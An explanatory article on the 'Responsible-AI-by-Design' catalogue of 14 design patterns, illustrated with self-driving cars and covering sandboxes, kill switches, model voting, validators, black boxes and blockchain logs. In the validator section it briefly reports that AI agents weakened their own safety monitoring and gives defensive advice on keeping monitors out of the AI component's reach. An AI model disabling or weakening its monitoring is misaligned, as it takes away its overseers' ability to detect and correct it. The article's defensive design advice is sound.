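# Xiwei Xu and the "Responsible-AI-by-Design" pattern collection in IEEE Software

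## What the article offers software architects and how to use it

Responsible AI is the practice of building and running AI systems so that they respect principles such as privacy, safety, fairness and accountability. Governments, companies and research institutes have published many lists of these principles, but most are too general to build from. A developer who reads that a system must be accountable still does not know which component to add. Technical research is more detailed, but Lu, Zhu and colleagues argued in *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022) that it has mostly dealt with the few principles that lend themselves to mathematics, such as fairness. A car maker can use a fairness metric to check how well a pedestrian detector works for different groups of people, but not to decide who should be able to switch the detector off or what the car should record before a crash.

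The final version, *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2023), appeared in the magazine IEEE Software and presents 14 design patterns for the whole system: the AI component, which contains a trained model, and everything around it. All 14 are product patterns, meaning features that an architect builds into the AI system itself. The collection does not cover rules for the organisation or good practice in development. Most of the examples come from self-driving cars.

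*Responsible-AI-by-Design* first appeared as a preprint on 2 March 2022 and was revised on 20 September. IEEE published the final article online on 5 January 2023 and in the May–June issue, on pages 63 to 71. The journal version is not open access, so the details of the patterns come from the preprints, mainly the September one.

The article gives architects roughly a paragraph and a table row per pattern, largely because of the magazine's format. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Call for Papers*, IEEE Software is for developers and managers who want to keep up with changing technology. The magazine currently limits submissions to 4,200 words, counting each figure as 250, and to 15 references. Under those limits, the three figures in the September preprint would leave fewer than 250 words for each pattern, even without an introduction.

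### The interviews that came before

*Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports the group's earlier interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at one national science agency about how they handle ethical principles. The interviews took place between February and April 2021 and lasted 22 to 59 minutes. Ten interviewees worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five in land and water. Twelve led a team or group. The researchers gave each interviewee a summary of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles beforehand, then coded the transcripts by principle. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and human-centred values in only three.

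In much of the work the interviewees described, ethics was a one-off exercise. Teams assessed risk only once during development, although the system might keep learning afterwards. They left ethical requirements out or wrote them as broad objectives that nobody could verify. They gave little attention to the architecture of the system around the model. Many wanted to keep monitoring a system after release but found little guidance in existing practice for operating machine-learning systems.

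Several of the later patterns are recognisable in the interviews. One interviewee described a clinical system in which doctors could still put forward patients the model had not flagged as high risk. Another wanted version control and an immutable log, a record that nobody can alter unnoticed, because in a complex system "you have to keep more evidence along the way". An interviewee discussing autonomous drones asked what happens if the remote pilot flicks the switch to disable the system and nothing happens.

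The interviews are decent evidence that the gap existed in one organisation, but weaker evidence about the industry. Lu and colleagues note that most of the interviewees were researchers who focused on developing models. They would have less to say about system architecture, so its apparent neglect may partly reflect the sample. Lu's team concedes that the opinions may not represent the whole community, though they think the study generalises to most AI development teams.

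The interview study also distinguished trustworthiness from trust, and the 2023 article relies on that distinction. Trustworthiness is a system's ability to meet the ethical principles, while trust is the user's estimate of that ability. The estimate can be wrong, so people may avoid a trustworthy system or rely too much on an untrustworthy one.

### The authors, and Xu's part

All four authors worked at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. In May 2026, CSIRO announced that it would combine Data61 with its manufacturing unit as CSIRO Technology and gradually retire the Data61 name (CSIRO, 2026). Qinghua Lu, the first author, leads the Software Systems Research Group and sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI (CSIRO, *Dr Qinghua Lu*). Liming Zhu, the second, is a research director and a former head of Data61 (CSIRO, *Dr Liming Zhu*). Jon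 Whittle, once director of CSIRO's AI capability, now holds a fellowship in Melbourne (Melbourne Business School, *Jon Whittle*).

Xiwei Xu, who also uses the name Sherry, is a principal research scientist in software architecture, the study of how a system is divided into components and how they connect. Much of her earlier work concerned blockchains, which are shared records that many computers add to and none can rewrite unnoticed. According to CSIRO's *Dr Sherry Xu*, her paper "The Blockchain as a Software Connector", whose co-authors include Zhu, won a Most Influential Paper Award in 2026 from the International Conference on Software Architecture. Xu was also first author of a catalogue of ways to build with blockchains. The extended version, *An Extended Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications* (Xu, Pautasso and colleagues, 2025), has 19 patterns in five categories, from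 data management to security.

Parts of the 2023 article resemble this earlier work. The article suggests that car makers could track their component suppliers through a blockchain registry, and that a blockchain could hold the rewards a system earns for good behaviour. The blockchain collection includes a contract registry and a pattern named incentive execution. The drawbacks are also similar, since Xu and colleagues give privacy and performance as blockchain's two main limitations. Two patterns in the article use an immutable log, and its summary table lists privacy as the drawback of one and performance as the drawback of the other.

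The blockchain research probably influenced the article. But there is not enough evidence to credit Xu personally with the parts that resemble it, because the article does not list individual contributions and Lu and Zhu also co-wrote the blockchain collection. The resemblance is also partly in the names. The contract registry in the blockchain collection helps developers upgrade programs that run on a blockchain, which is a different task from tracking car parts.

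Xu now works on AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools. *Everything is Context* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a file system for everything an agent reads and remembers, with a permanent history of each interaction. The work on patterns continues in *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, including Lu and Xu, 2026), which derives ten architectural patterns for the reusable packages of instructions that agents load while they run.

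### How the authors collected the patterns

A design pattern is a reusable solution to a problem that recurs in a given context. Software engineers document a pattern's drawbacks as well as its benefits, because adopting a pattern nearly always improves one quality of a system and worsens another. For example, running two copies of a component makes a system more tolerant of faults but more expensive to operate.

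Lu and colleagues found their patterns through a systematic literature review, a search that follows a protocol fixed in advance. To identify solutions for responsible AI, they searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Science Direct, Springer Link and Google Scholar for the terms "AI", "Responsible" and "Solution", along with synonyms and abbreviations. They kept papers that presented a concrete design or process solution and dropped those that discussed only high-level frameworks. The September preprint does not give the number of papers they kept, but for many of the patterns it cites known uses, which are existing products or tools that apply the pattern.

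The inclusion rule requires a concrete solution but no evidence that it works, so a pattern's presence in the collection shows little more than that researchers had proposed something like it. The group has since broadened its sources. For the 2026 patterns on agent skills, Xia and colleagues drew on the documentation of 36 working systems as well as 51 academic papers.

To connect the patterns with ethics, the authors borrowed a list of principles from a Harvard University study that had mapped existing guidelines. They folded professional responsibility into accountability, which left seven principles:

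- privacy
- accountability
- safety and security
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- human control of technology
- promotion of human values

### Choosing a pattern

The article gives architects a state diagram and a summary table. The diagram shows the life of a provisioned AI system, from before it is supplied for use until its owners abandon it, with each pattern attached to the state or transition where it can take effect. The table has a row for each pattern.

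An architect can start by finding the state that the problem belongs to, then list the patterns attached to it and compare their rows in the summary table. Each row covers the stakeholders affected, whether the pattern serves trust or trustworthiness, the relevant principles, the mechanisms, and the benefits and drawbacks. The row also lists related patterns, which the architect can follow to see what else the design may need.

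The 14 patterns fall into place roughly like this:

| State of the system | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Before supply | Bill of materials (record of components and suppliers); verifiable ethical credential (cryptographic proof of compliance) |
| Entering service | Ethical digital twin (simulation of the whole system); ethical sandbox (isolated environment for the AI component) |
| Making a decision | AI mode switcher (turns the AI component on or off); multi-model decision-maker (several models for one decision) |
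| Carrying out a task | Homogeneous redundancy (duplicate components of one type); continuous ethical validator (checks outcomes against requirements); incentive registry (record of rewards for behaviour) |
| Update | Federated learner (retrains locally at each client); co-versioning registry (tracks how components and data change together); ethical knowledge base (linked store of principles, rules and cases) |
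| Audit | Ethical black box (recorder of critical data); global-view auditor (accountability across several systems) |
| Abandonment | None |

Suppose a team is about to put a self-driving car into service with an unverified visual perception component. The diagram leads its architect to two patterns, the ethical digital twin and the ethical sandbox. Both serve trustworthiness, but their drawbacks differ. A digital twin is only as good as its simulation model, and it adds cost. A sandbox slows the system down and does not suit every case. A team with a poor simulator and spare computing power would lean towards the sandbox. The table also lists the two patterns as related, so the team could use both. Both rows also refer to the AI mode switcher, which applies in a later state, when the architect has to consider how to shut off the perception component once the car is on the road.

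The patterns fit the lifecycle states less neatly than the diagram suggests. Lu and colleagues introduce homogeneous redundancy alongside the decision-making patterns when they walk through the lifecycle, but they describe its cross-check as happening while the system executes a task. The digital twin can run before release or alongside the live system. An architect who reads only one row of the diagram could miss a suitable pattern, and can avoid this by following the related patterns.

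Starting from an ethical principle works much less well. Seven of the 14 patterns appear to carry a "yes" for all seven principles:

- verifiable ethical credential
- ethical digital twin
- incentive registry
- continuous ethical validator
- ethical knowledge base
- ethical black box
- global-view auditor

An architect who filters for privacy still has at least nine candidates. For safety and security, the table clearly rules out only the co-versioning registry. The group's 2021 paper graded relevance as high, medium or low. The later table keeps the heading "degree of relevance", but its entries are just "yes" or "N/A".

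A "yes" in the table does not show whether a pattern helps or harms a principle, so it would be a mistake to choose a pattern to protect personal data just because it has a "yes" for privacy. The ethical black box has one, but privacy is also its only listed drawback. The incentive registry has one too, and its listed drawbacks include a possible privacy breach.

Architects can narrow the choice further with the column for trust and trustworthiness. Four patterns serve trust alone: the bill of materials, the verifiable ethical credential, the ethical black box and the global-view auditor. They all produce evidence that others can inspect. The AI mode switcher and the co-versioning registry serve both aims, and the other eight serve trustworthiness. If a system already behaves well but customers or regulators doubt it, the architect can start with the four trust patterns. An architect whose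 system misbehaves should look elsewhere first, because better records will not fix the behaviour.

The article's table doesn't describe when each pattern fits. In the blockchain collection, Xu and colleagues give every pattern a context, a problem and a set of "forces", the competing demands that make the problem hard. For context, the article's table lists only stakeholders, and for the problem, only the pattern's objective and the principles it touches. The short descriptions in the text fill in some of the missing detail, usually with an example from driving. An architect in medicine or banking has to work out the forces alone. The sensible order is to choose patterns by state, then by objective and drawbacks, and then to check the design against the principles for gaps.

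## Patterns that test, limit and check the AI component

Six of the 14 patterns deal with the fact that an AI component will sometimes be wrong. They roughly follow the order of the lifecycle diagram, from simulation before release to checks on the running system. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the group's full catalogue, describes the same six at greater length and lists existing products for each, though a product's existence does not prove that the pattern works.

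### Ethical digital twin

Road testing is an expensive and dangerous way to find out how a car responds when a child runs out between parked vans. With an ethical digital twin, engineers can simulate that scene repeatedly before the car goes on the road. When the twin runs alongside a car in service, it takes in live data, predicts the result of a decision and sends an alert before the decision takes effect. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* gives the example of a manufacturer that uses data from the road to explore the limits of its vehicles. Lu and colleagues name two driving simulators, NVIDIA DRIVE Sim and rfPro.

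When the simulation model is poor, the car behaves well in the twin and badly on the road. Engineers can check for this by replaying recorded drives in the twin. If the twin predicts a 30-metre stop on a wet road where the real car needed 36 metres, its results for wet roads are unreliable until someone corrects the model. Replays do not help with situations that no car has met and no engineer has thought to include. Live use adds a time limit, since a prediction that takes half a second comes too late for a braking decision due in a fifth of a second.

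### Ethical sandbox

A faulty AI component can harm the parts around it. The ethical sandbox runs the component separately so that its output and crashes do not reach the rest of the system. In the car example, this is again the unverified visual perception component. Lu and colleagues name Fastcase AI Sandbox, among other products. It lets users upload and analyse datasets in a secure environment, which is quite different from isolating a component in a moving car.

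The pattern has two controls. The ethical margin is the highest tolerable probability of violating the ethical requirements. The watchdog is a timer that limits how long the component runs. In the full catalogue's example, the perception component is active for only five minutes, on bridges built especially for autonomous vehicles. This example is hard to reconcile with the catalogue's description of a sandbox as an emulated environment with no access to the rest of the system. Driving over a real bridge is a safe way to collect the component's mistakes if its output never reaches the steering. But if the output does steer the car, most of the protection comes from the watchdog and the choice of bridge.

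Neither text explains how to show that a component is within its margin, but the statistics are simple. Suppose the team sets the margin at 1 violation in 1,000 runs. If that were the true rate, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row would be $0.999^n$, which drops below 5% when $n$ reaches 2,995. So the team needs about 3,000 independent runs without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the test plan allows for one violation, the team needs about 4,700 runs. For a margin of one in a million, it needs about three million clean runs.

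At five minutes each, 3,000 runs take 250 hours. The runs also have to be independent, so 3,000 crossings of the same bridge on sunny afternoons count as far fewer. Each new version of the model needs a new set of runs. Testing in the digital twin takes much less time, but the resulting upper bound applies only to violations in the simulator.

The margin also needs to be stated for a given length of driving time, since one violation in 1,000 five-minute runs is about a 1.2% chance of a violation in an hour of driving. The watchdog reduces exposure but doesn't make any given minute safer. If a perception component times out halfway across a bridge, the car needs something else to steer by.

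The team must first decide what counts as a violation. A sensor can record when a vehicle passes within a metre of a pedestrian, but unfairness usually can't be detected from a single run. If a detector misses wheelchair users twice as often as other pedestrians, the team needs a large sample of each group to see the difference. For a requirement such as respect for human dignity, people may not agree on any event to count. The March 2022 preprint of *Responsible-AI-by-Design* lists the difficulty of defining violations among the sandbox's drawbacks, along with slower performance. If the sandbox records no violations, the component may be safe, or the team may have defined violations too narrowly.

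The isolation can also fail. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had left test environments for its models connected to the internet. It said it believed the resulting incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended. A team should therefore verify the isolation before each series of tests and treat any traffic across the boundary as a failure.

### AI mode switcher

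A designer cannot settle in advance every situation in which a car should drive itself. The AI mode switcher leaves that choice until the system is running, when a user or operator can turn the AI component on or off. The pattern bundles several mechanisms, each of which can come too late:

| Mechanism | Effect | Too late when |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in guard | The component starts only under set conditions, such as approved roads | Conditions change after the start, or the guard misjudges them |
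| Human approval | A person accepts or rejects a decision before it takes effect | The decision is due sooner than a person can review it |
| Override | A person replaces the decision, for example by skipping a proposed route | The car is already committed to the manoeuvre |
| Kill switch | The component shuts down at once | The harm is done, or the car needs the component in order to stop safely |
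| Fallback | The system returns to its state before the decision | The action is irreversible, such as a collision |

Time is the main problem in a car. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 56 metres in the two seconds a driver may take to notice a problem and grab the wheel. Human approval is too slow for steering and braking at that speed, though it suits the choice of a route. The guard acts before the component starts, which makes it the best fit for fast decisions. But it needs its own source of information. If it uses the perception component's camera to check the weather, fog can impair both.

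The kill switch in *Responsible-AI-by-Design* turns off the automated driving system and disconnects it from the internet. Someone or something else must then stop the moving car. The March preprint therefore lists the quality of the non-AI component as a limit on the pattern, along with the assignment of responsibility and use in real-time systems. Baidu's Robobus, a self-driving minibus, requires a staff member in the seat for the handover, who can switch to manual driving by braking. Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot can turn its features on or off and override them on the road.

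The most obvious failure is a switch that does nothing when someone flicks it, which worried the drone interviewee in 2021. Regular drills that time how long the switch takes to work will find this. Inattentive reviewers are harder to spot. If reviewers approve 10,000 decisions in a row, the AI may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Slipping in some decisions that they ought to reject will show which it is.

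### Multi-model decision-maker

A single model can be wrong without any sign of error. The multi-model decision-maker runs different models on the same task, such as several algorithms for a car's visual perception, and compares their answers. The pattern also covers a car that uses different models in different regions, but this doesn't check one model against another.

Lu and colleagues describe three ways to reach a decision: take the majority answer, accept only unanimous answers, or let a person decide. The known uses they cite include scikit-learn, a Python package that can combine several learning algorithms, and IBM's Watson Natural Language Understanding, which combines predictions from several emotion-detection models. The drawbacks listed in the March preprint are more development work, a need for specialised skills and less efficient training.

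How much the comparison helps depends on whether the models make their mistakes separately. Take three models that each err on 5% of yes-or-no cases, such as whether a pedestrian is in the lane. These figures are invented. If the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only when two or three models err together:

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.007$$

If three models each err on 5% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs on 0.7%, a sevenfold improvement. If all three fail together on 2% of cases, perhaps in low sun, and only their remaining errors are independent, the majority vote errs on 2.3%, even though each model still errs on 5% overall.

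| Arrangement | Majority wrong | Unanimous but wrong | Undecided if unanimity is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, independent errors | 0.7% | 0.01% | 14% |
| Different models, 2% shared failures | 2.3% | 2% | 9% |
| Identical deterministic copies, same input | 5% | 5% | 0% |

When the models fail on the same cases, the share of cases that a unanimity rule leaves undecided falls from 14% to 9%, but unanimous wrong answers rise from about 1 case in 8,000 to 1 in 50. The rule looks better because the models agree more often. The team can't detect the problem from that agreement, so it has to compare the models' answers with known correct ones.

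A system also needs a default for undecided cases. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two systems with sensible ones. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if they differed by a large enough amount, because the crew had backup procedures. On Swedish railways, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has no equally simple safe state.

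Architects can choose voting rules other than majority and unanimity, since the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. A car could brake if any one of the three models detects a pedestrian. If the models' errors were independent, it would miss about 1 pedestrian in 8,000 but brake unnecessarily in 14% of empty-road cases. With the shared failures, it would miss 1 in 50. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analyzes votes from 28 language models on four tasks and reports that shared errors could change which threshold has the lowest expected loss. An architect who assumes independence may therefore pick the wrong voting rule.

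### Homogeneous redundancy

Homogeneous redundancy uses several components of the same type and cross-checks their outputs. For example, a car might have two brake controllers. Lu and colleagues point to Waymo, whose self-driving cars have redundant systems for braking, steering and inertial measurement, the last of which helps track the vehicle's position. They list higher cost and slower performance as drawbacks.

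In the full catalogue, Lu and colleagues liken this pattern to N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. But they call for "redundant and identical AI components", which does not fit the analogy because N-version programming depends on the versions being different. Three copies of one deterministic model give the same answer for the same image, so all three still err on the same 5% of cases.

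Identical copies are useful against faults that affect one copy at a time, such as a dead sensor, damaged memory, a crashed process or hardware that an attacker has tampered with. Waymo's brakes are a good example. With two copies, a disagreement shows that something has failed but not which copy is at fault, so a system that must keep running needs a third copy or another test. Identical copies don't protect against a gap in the training data or a design mistake, because they all share it. The pattern is meant to cover uncertain AI components as well as malicious hardware, but it suits the hardware much better. Copies with the same fault can agree on a wrong decision, so a log with no disagreements is weak evidence that the decisions were right.

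### Evidence on shared errors

Using different versions helps less than the independence calculation suggests. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote independently to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million random cases. The researchers compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a trusted reference program.

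Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the cases. The researchers' test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. The researchers concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They also cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications.

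Programs written by AI coding agents also tend to fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle around them.

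Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which any two better ones can outvote. The shared mistake was harder to remove, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Voting between versions seems to protect well against one bad version but poorly against a common misunderstanding.

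Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading every model in a voting system may therefore make their errors less independent.

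A standard formula converts this correlation into a number of effective votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of models and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation was 0.39, which makes nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time. The invented example with 2% shared failures also has a correlation of about 0.39, so it is not especially pessimistic.

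The same formula shows how little is gained by running copies of one model. Repeated runs of a language model are similar, though not identical. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, the errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, against 0.59 for two different models. Three runs of one model are then worth 1.07 votes, and three different models 1.38. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each run a different reasoning strategy to add variety did not work in competition mathematics.

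A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Average correlation doesn't show how often every model fails at once, which is the figure that matters most for safety. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A vote that selects one of the models' answers could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the problems. Before building a voting system, an architect can estimate this ceiling for their own models from one test set with known answers and compare it with the best single model's score.

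These results come from text and mathematics, so the percentages do not apply to cars, but the cause probably does. Perception models that learned from similar images are likely to fail on the same scenes. A team that wants real variety could combine different kinds of sensor, such as camera and radar, and still measure the shared failures.

### Continuous ethical validator

A risk assessment before release goes out of date when the model keeps learning. The continuous ethical validator keeps checking outcomes against the ethical requirements while the system runs. It covers both decisions and their consequences, including whether the system delivers its intended benefit and behaves appropriately in the situation. In the car example, it checks the path the navigation system recommends.

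The team decides when and how often the checks run and which conditions trigger an alert. When the system meets one of those conditions, the validator sends feedback tied to the current version and a rebuild alert, which signals that the developers need to rebuild the system. If the validator runs once a night, a bad update can guide a full day of journeys before anyone is alerted. Because the alert also does not stop the car, serious violations need a direct link to the mode switcher.

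Like the sandbox, the validator can only check what the team can measure. The tools that Lu and colleagues cite track measurable properties, such as changes in a model's bias (Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor) or data quality and model drift (Qualdo). A team can turn "keep traffic away from schools" into a test by counting routes that pass a school gate between eight and nine in the morning. "Respect the neighbourhood" has no direct measure, and a substitute such as the number of complaints misses residents who don't know where to complain. Requirements without a convincing measure need periodic review by people, including some whom the system affects.

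If a validator produces no alerts, the system may be behaving well or the validator may be broken. A team can tell which by occasionally planting a known violation and checking that the alert arrives. Even with a working validator, 100 journeys without an alert rule out only violation rates above about 3%, by the same arithmetic as for the sandbox.

The AI component must also be unable to tamper with the validator. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. An architect can run the validator on separate infrastructure, under credentials that the AI component does not hold, and set up an alarm that alerts a person whenever the monitoring data stops arriving.

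## Patterns for records, updates and audits

When the continuous ethical validator raises an alert, someone has to find out which model was running, what data it was trained on and who supplied it. Most of the remaining eight patterns keep records that help answer these questions.

### Before use

A car maker builds an AI system partly from other companies' components. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of those components. In *Responsible-AI-by-Design*, each entry gives the component's name, version, supplier and dependencies, as well as who wrote the record and when. The car maker can attach context documents, such as a model card that describes a model's intended use and limits. If the supplier of a navigation component reports a fault in version 3.1, the car maker can look up where it used that version.

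The stated drawback is the effort of managing the list. In the full catalogue, Lu and colleagues add that the list may need frequent updates as the system changes. A team that retrains a perception model every week has 52 versions to record in a year, and if it misses one, the list no longer matches the model in the car. Version numbers can also be wrong, because people forget to change them. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, is safer because it changes if even one bit of the file does. The article's fields do not include a hash, so an architect should add one for each model file and have the build system generate the list automatically.

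A verifiable ethical credential is a cryptographically signed statement that a system, component, organisation or person complies with ethical requirements. In the car example, the driver scans a credential to show that they can drive safely, and checks the automated driving system's credential on the centre console. A driver who trusts the issuing authority can then trust the car too.

The signature shows who issued the credential and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the issuer tested the car well. Lu and colleagues warn in the article's table that organisations may set a credential once and forget it. A credential issued in January provides little evidence about a model installed in June, so the team can tie each credential to the hash of one model version and give it an expiry date. SecureKey, the product Lu and colleagues cite, manages identities, and a driver's identity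 is much easier to certify than a car's respect for human values.

### During use and updates

A perception model can start to cause problems when another component changes. If engineers update only the braking software, they may have tested the new version and the model separately but never together. A co-versioning registry records which component versions belong together and the data, code and configuration that produced each model. The article's example links versions of a visual perception model to their training datasets. An engineer who finds a fault in model 4.2 can look up its training data, then find every other model trained on the same data.

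The registry and the bill of materials both contain version numbers, but the bill of materials mainly covers contents and suppliers, while the registry shows how the parts changed together. Tools such as MLflow Model Registry and Data Version Control track what goes into a model. According to the full catalogue, industry tools focus on that level, so a team may have to link the model to the rest of the car on its own.

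The stated drawback is storage. A team that saves a full copy of a 50-terabyte dataset every month fills 600 terabytes in a year. Saving only the files that changed takes much less space. Saving only a hash takes almost none, but the team can use a hash only to confirm that it has found the right dataset, not to recreate one it has deleted.

With a federated learner, cars can improve a shared model without sending their camera footage to the manufacturer. Each car trains a copy on its own footage and sends its model changes to a central server, which combines them into a global model. The March preprint lists three drawbacks: more development work, slower performance and possible sampling bias. For example, if cars with fast connections send most of the updates, the model may learn mostly from city footage.

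Federated learning also limits what auditors can trace. The co-versioning registry can link a global model to the local models behind it, but the footage stays in the cars and may not be kept for long. If the model learns something wrong, investigators may be able to identify which cars it learned from but not which scenes.

The rules for a self-driving car are scattered across laws and guidelines that developers may never read. An ethical knowledge base links these rules in a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and relationships that software can search. A program could use a graph built from a privacy act to check whether the interfaces that software components use to exchange data comply with the act. The program may also need a map of which functions call which, because location data can pass through several interfaces before it leaves the car. The stated drawbacks are development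 effort and the need for specialised skills. Someone also has to update the graph when the law changes, and software can't easily apply a rule that depends on what is "reasonable".

An incentive registry records rewards for a system's ethical behaviour, such as a car planning a path without ethical risks. A reward affects the system only if training uses that reward, for example through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns more reward. The listed drawbacks are a possible privacy breach, slower performance and dependence on how the incentives are designed.

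"Responsible-AI-by-Design" raises doubts about the rewards. The ethical impact of a decision can be hard to measure, especially for human values. All the stakeholders have to agree on the rewards, although they may see the impact differently, and the principles can conflict. For example, a reward for keeping cars off residential streets benefits the residents there, but it sends more traffic past people on the main road and delays passengers, so someone has to decide how much delay is acceptable for a quieter street.

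The full catalogue lists two known uses of the incentive registry, and neither shows that rewards make an AI system behave more ethically. One encourages open practices among researchers. The other, FLoBC, rewards participants in federated learning for legitimate training and punishes malicious participants. The incentive registry seems to be the weakest of the eight patterns, and an architect can leave it out until the stakeholders have agreed on something measurable.

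### After an accident or near miss

The ethical black box is based on the aircraft flight recorder. It continuously records sensor data, the system's internal status and decisions, the behaviour of the system and the driver, and the effects, along with times and locations. Lu and colleagues cite RoBoTIPS, a project to develop such a recorder for social robots. Besides the privacy problem, the March preprint lists slower performance and more development work as drawbacks.

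The architect has to decide what the box records. If it keeps only the model's conclusion, such as "pedestrian at 12 metres", it needs little storage, but nobody can check the conclusion later. Raw camera and radar data make that check possible, but they take more storage and reduce privacy. One compromise is to keep conclusions for the whole journey and raw data for the minute around a collision or near miss. The team then has to define a near miss. If hard braking is the trigger, the box will discard the raw data from a near miss with a cyclist the car didn't detect, because the car wouldn't have braked.

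The global-view auditor collects data from several AI systems, or from several components of one system, and looks for discrepancies. The results can help establish liability after an accident. While cars are driving, the auditor can also warn a car whose perception seems wrong, or let it use another car's data about what is around a corner. The drawbacks listed are slower performance and, in the March preprint, a possible privacy breach.

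Detecting a disagreement is much easier than determining which component is wrong. In the full catalogue, the auditor alerts the component with the wrong perception, but Lu and colleagues don't explain how it would identify that component. A third car may help if it uses a different perception model. Live sharing adds another danger, because a false report of an obstacle could make other cars brake. It also matters who runs the auditor, since a car maker has little reason to accept a finding from a rival's software.

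### Tracing a collision through the records

Suppose self-driving car A approaches stationary self-driving car B at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and hits it. For the same moment shortly before the impact, A's log records a gap of 12 metres between them, while B's log records 7 metres.

The difference matters. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, and ignoring any delay before the brakes act, car A needs this distance to stop:

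$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 7.1 \text{ metres}$$

If the gap was 12 metres, A had room to stop, and investigators should look at its planning software and brakes. If it was 7 metres, A probably could not stop, and its perception model had overestimated the gap.

The black boxes keep both readings. The global-view auditor compares the logs and finds the conflict, which neither log shows alone. Investigators should then check the clocks. The gap shrinks by 5 metres in half a second, so if B's clock runs half a second behind A's, both readings are right. The cars may also measure from different points, such as a roof sensor and a front bumper.

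If the clocks and measuring points agree, the investigators can check the co-versioning registry, which shows that A was running perception model 4.2 and links that version to its training data. If the data contain few night scenes and the collision happened at night, the shortage may have contributed, but the investigators would need more evidence to establish that. They can run A's saved sensor data through model 4.2 again. If the result is 12 metres, the log correctly recorded the model's output, though the real gap may have been different. If the result differs, the version record may be wrong or the hardware may have failed. They can also run model 4.1 on the same data to see whether the update changed the reading.

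The bill of materials lists the supplier of the perception component, so the manufacturer can contact that company and look for other cars with the same version. If the entry includes a hash, investigators can check whether A was running the file the supplier delivered. They should check B's model the same way, since B may be the car that was wrong.

None of these records contains the true distance. Investigators have to establish it from other evidence, such as a roadside camera or marks on the road, and they may not succeed.

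Even if they show that the gap was 7 metres, they still have to work out who is liable. The supplier may have sold a faulty model, the manufacturer may have ignored a warning about using it at night, or the fleet operator may have postponed an update that fixed the fault. Courts decide liability from duties and contracts as well as from technical records. The auditor helps to gather the evidence, although the article describes it as identifying liability.

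### Blockchain and immutable logs

All the pattern descriptions except the one for the ethical knowledge base, seven of the eight, mention a blockchain or another immutable record. The case for such a record is fairly strong after a collision, because the manufacturers, suppliers and insurers all have money at stake and none would want to rely on a log that another controls. On a blockchain, each block contains a hash of the one before, so a change to an old entry breaks the chain. Xu and colleagues explain that the participants can agree on a shared history without trusting a central party. Digital signatures also make it hard for a company to deny that it wrote an entry.

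How much protection this gives depends on who runs the blockchain. Several organisations control a consortium blockchain, which would suit a group of car makers and insurers. Only one organisation can write to a private blockchain, so outsiders still have to trust that organisation. The protection also fails if a majority of the network's members agree to revise the records, and in a consortium of three companies, two might be enough.

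An immutable record can still be false. If A's model misjudges the gap as 12 metres, the blockchain preserves that error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the computers validating an entry can check its signature but not whether outside data are correct. Taking data from several sources reduces the risk, but the majority answer can still be wrong.

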